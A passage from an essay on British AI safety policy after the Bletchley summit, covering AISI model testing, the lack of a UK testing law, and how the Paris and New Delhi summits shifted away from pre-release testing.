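Sunak's argument about knowledge has fared worse. He expected tests to provide the evidence for binding rules. After three years of testing, AISI knows far more about models than any government did in 2023, but Britain still has no law requiring developers to submit models for testing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that the Labour government may have delayed its promised bill because it feared losing American companies' investment. A lack of knowledge was a plausible reason to wait in 2023, but the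 later delays have more to do with economic policy and Britain's weak bargaining position.

The EU faced the same scientific uncertainty as Britain, but it had a much larger market and was willing to regulate. The European Commission can now demand access to models on sale in the EU. This supports the view that Britain relied on cooperation partly because it had less to bargain with.

France called the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and shifted much of its focus to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. The final statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no promise about testing unreleased models.

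China signed the Paris statement, but the US and the UK did not. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Britain still wanted the kind of security cooperation it had arranged on the second day at Bletchley, but a broad summit with China as a full participant was a poor place to pursue it.

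India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. Testing had a different purpose there than at Bletchley and Seoul. Leading companies promised to improve evaluations of how well their models work in different languages and cultures, and to share anonymised data on how people use AI. The summit's declaration also supported a voluntary collection of shared tools and benchmarks, but none of these measures gave governments early access to a model.

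The change partly fulfilled Martin's prediction that countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil would demand a greater say. A farmer who asks a chatbot for advice in Telugu needs to know whether the answer is right, and she cannot learn that from a secret hacking test in London. But the Indian approach did not replace AISI's, because a model that answers well in every language could still help someone attack a hospital.

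Clifford's description of a thin global layer and a thicker one among allies fits both summits better than the idea that governments chose testing mainly as a step towards rules, because neither summit produced rules. Even the allied layer proved less reliable than Clifford expected. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers.

The proposals that governments passed over in 2023 are still being made. In January 2026, a speaker in Parliament again called for a moratorium on developing superintelligent AI and for an international agreement. The speaker doubted the timing, saying that these were "not exactly fertile times to propose international agreements", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief.
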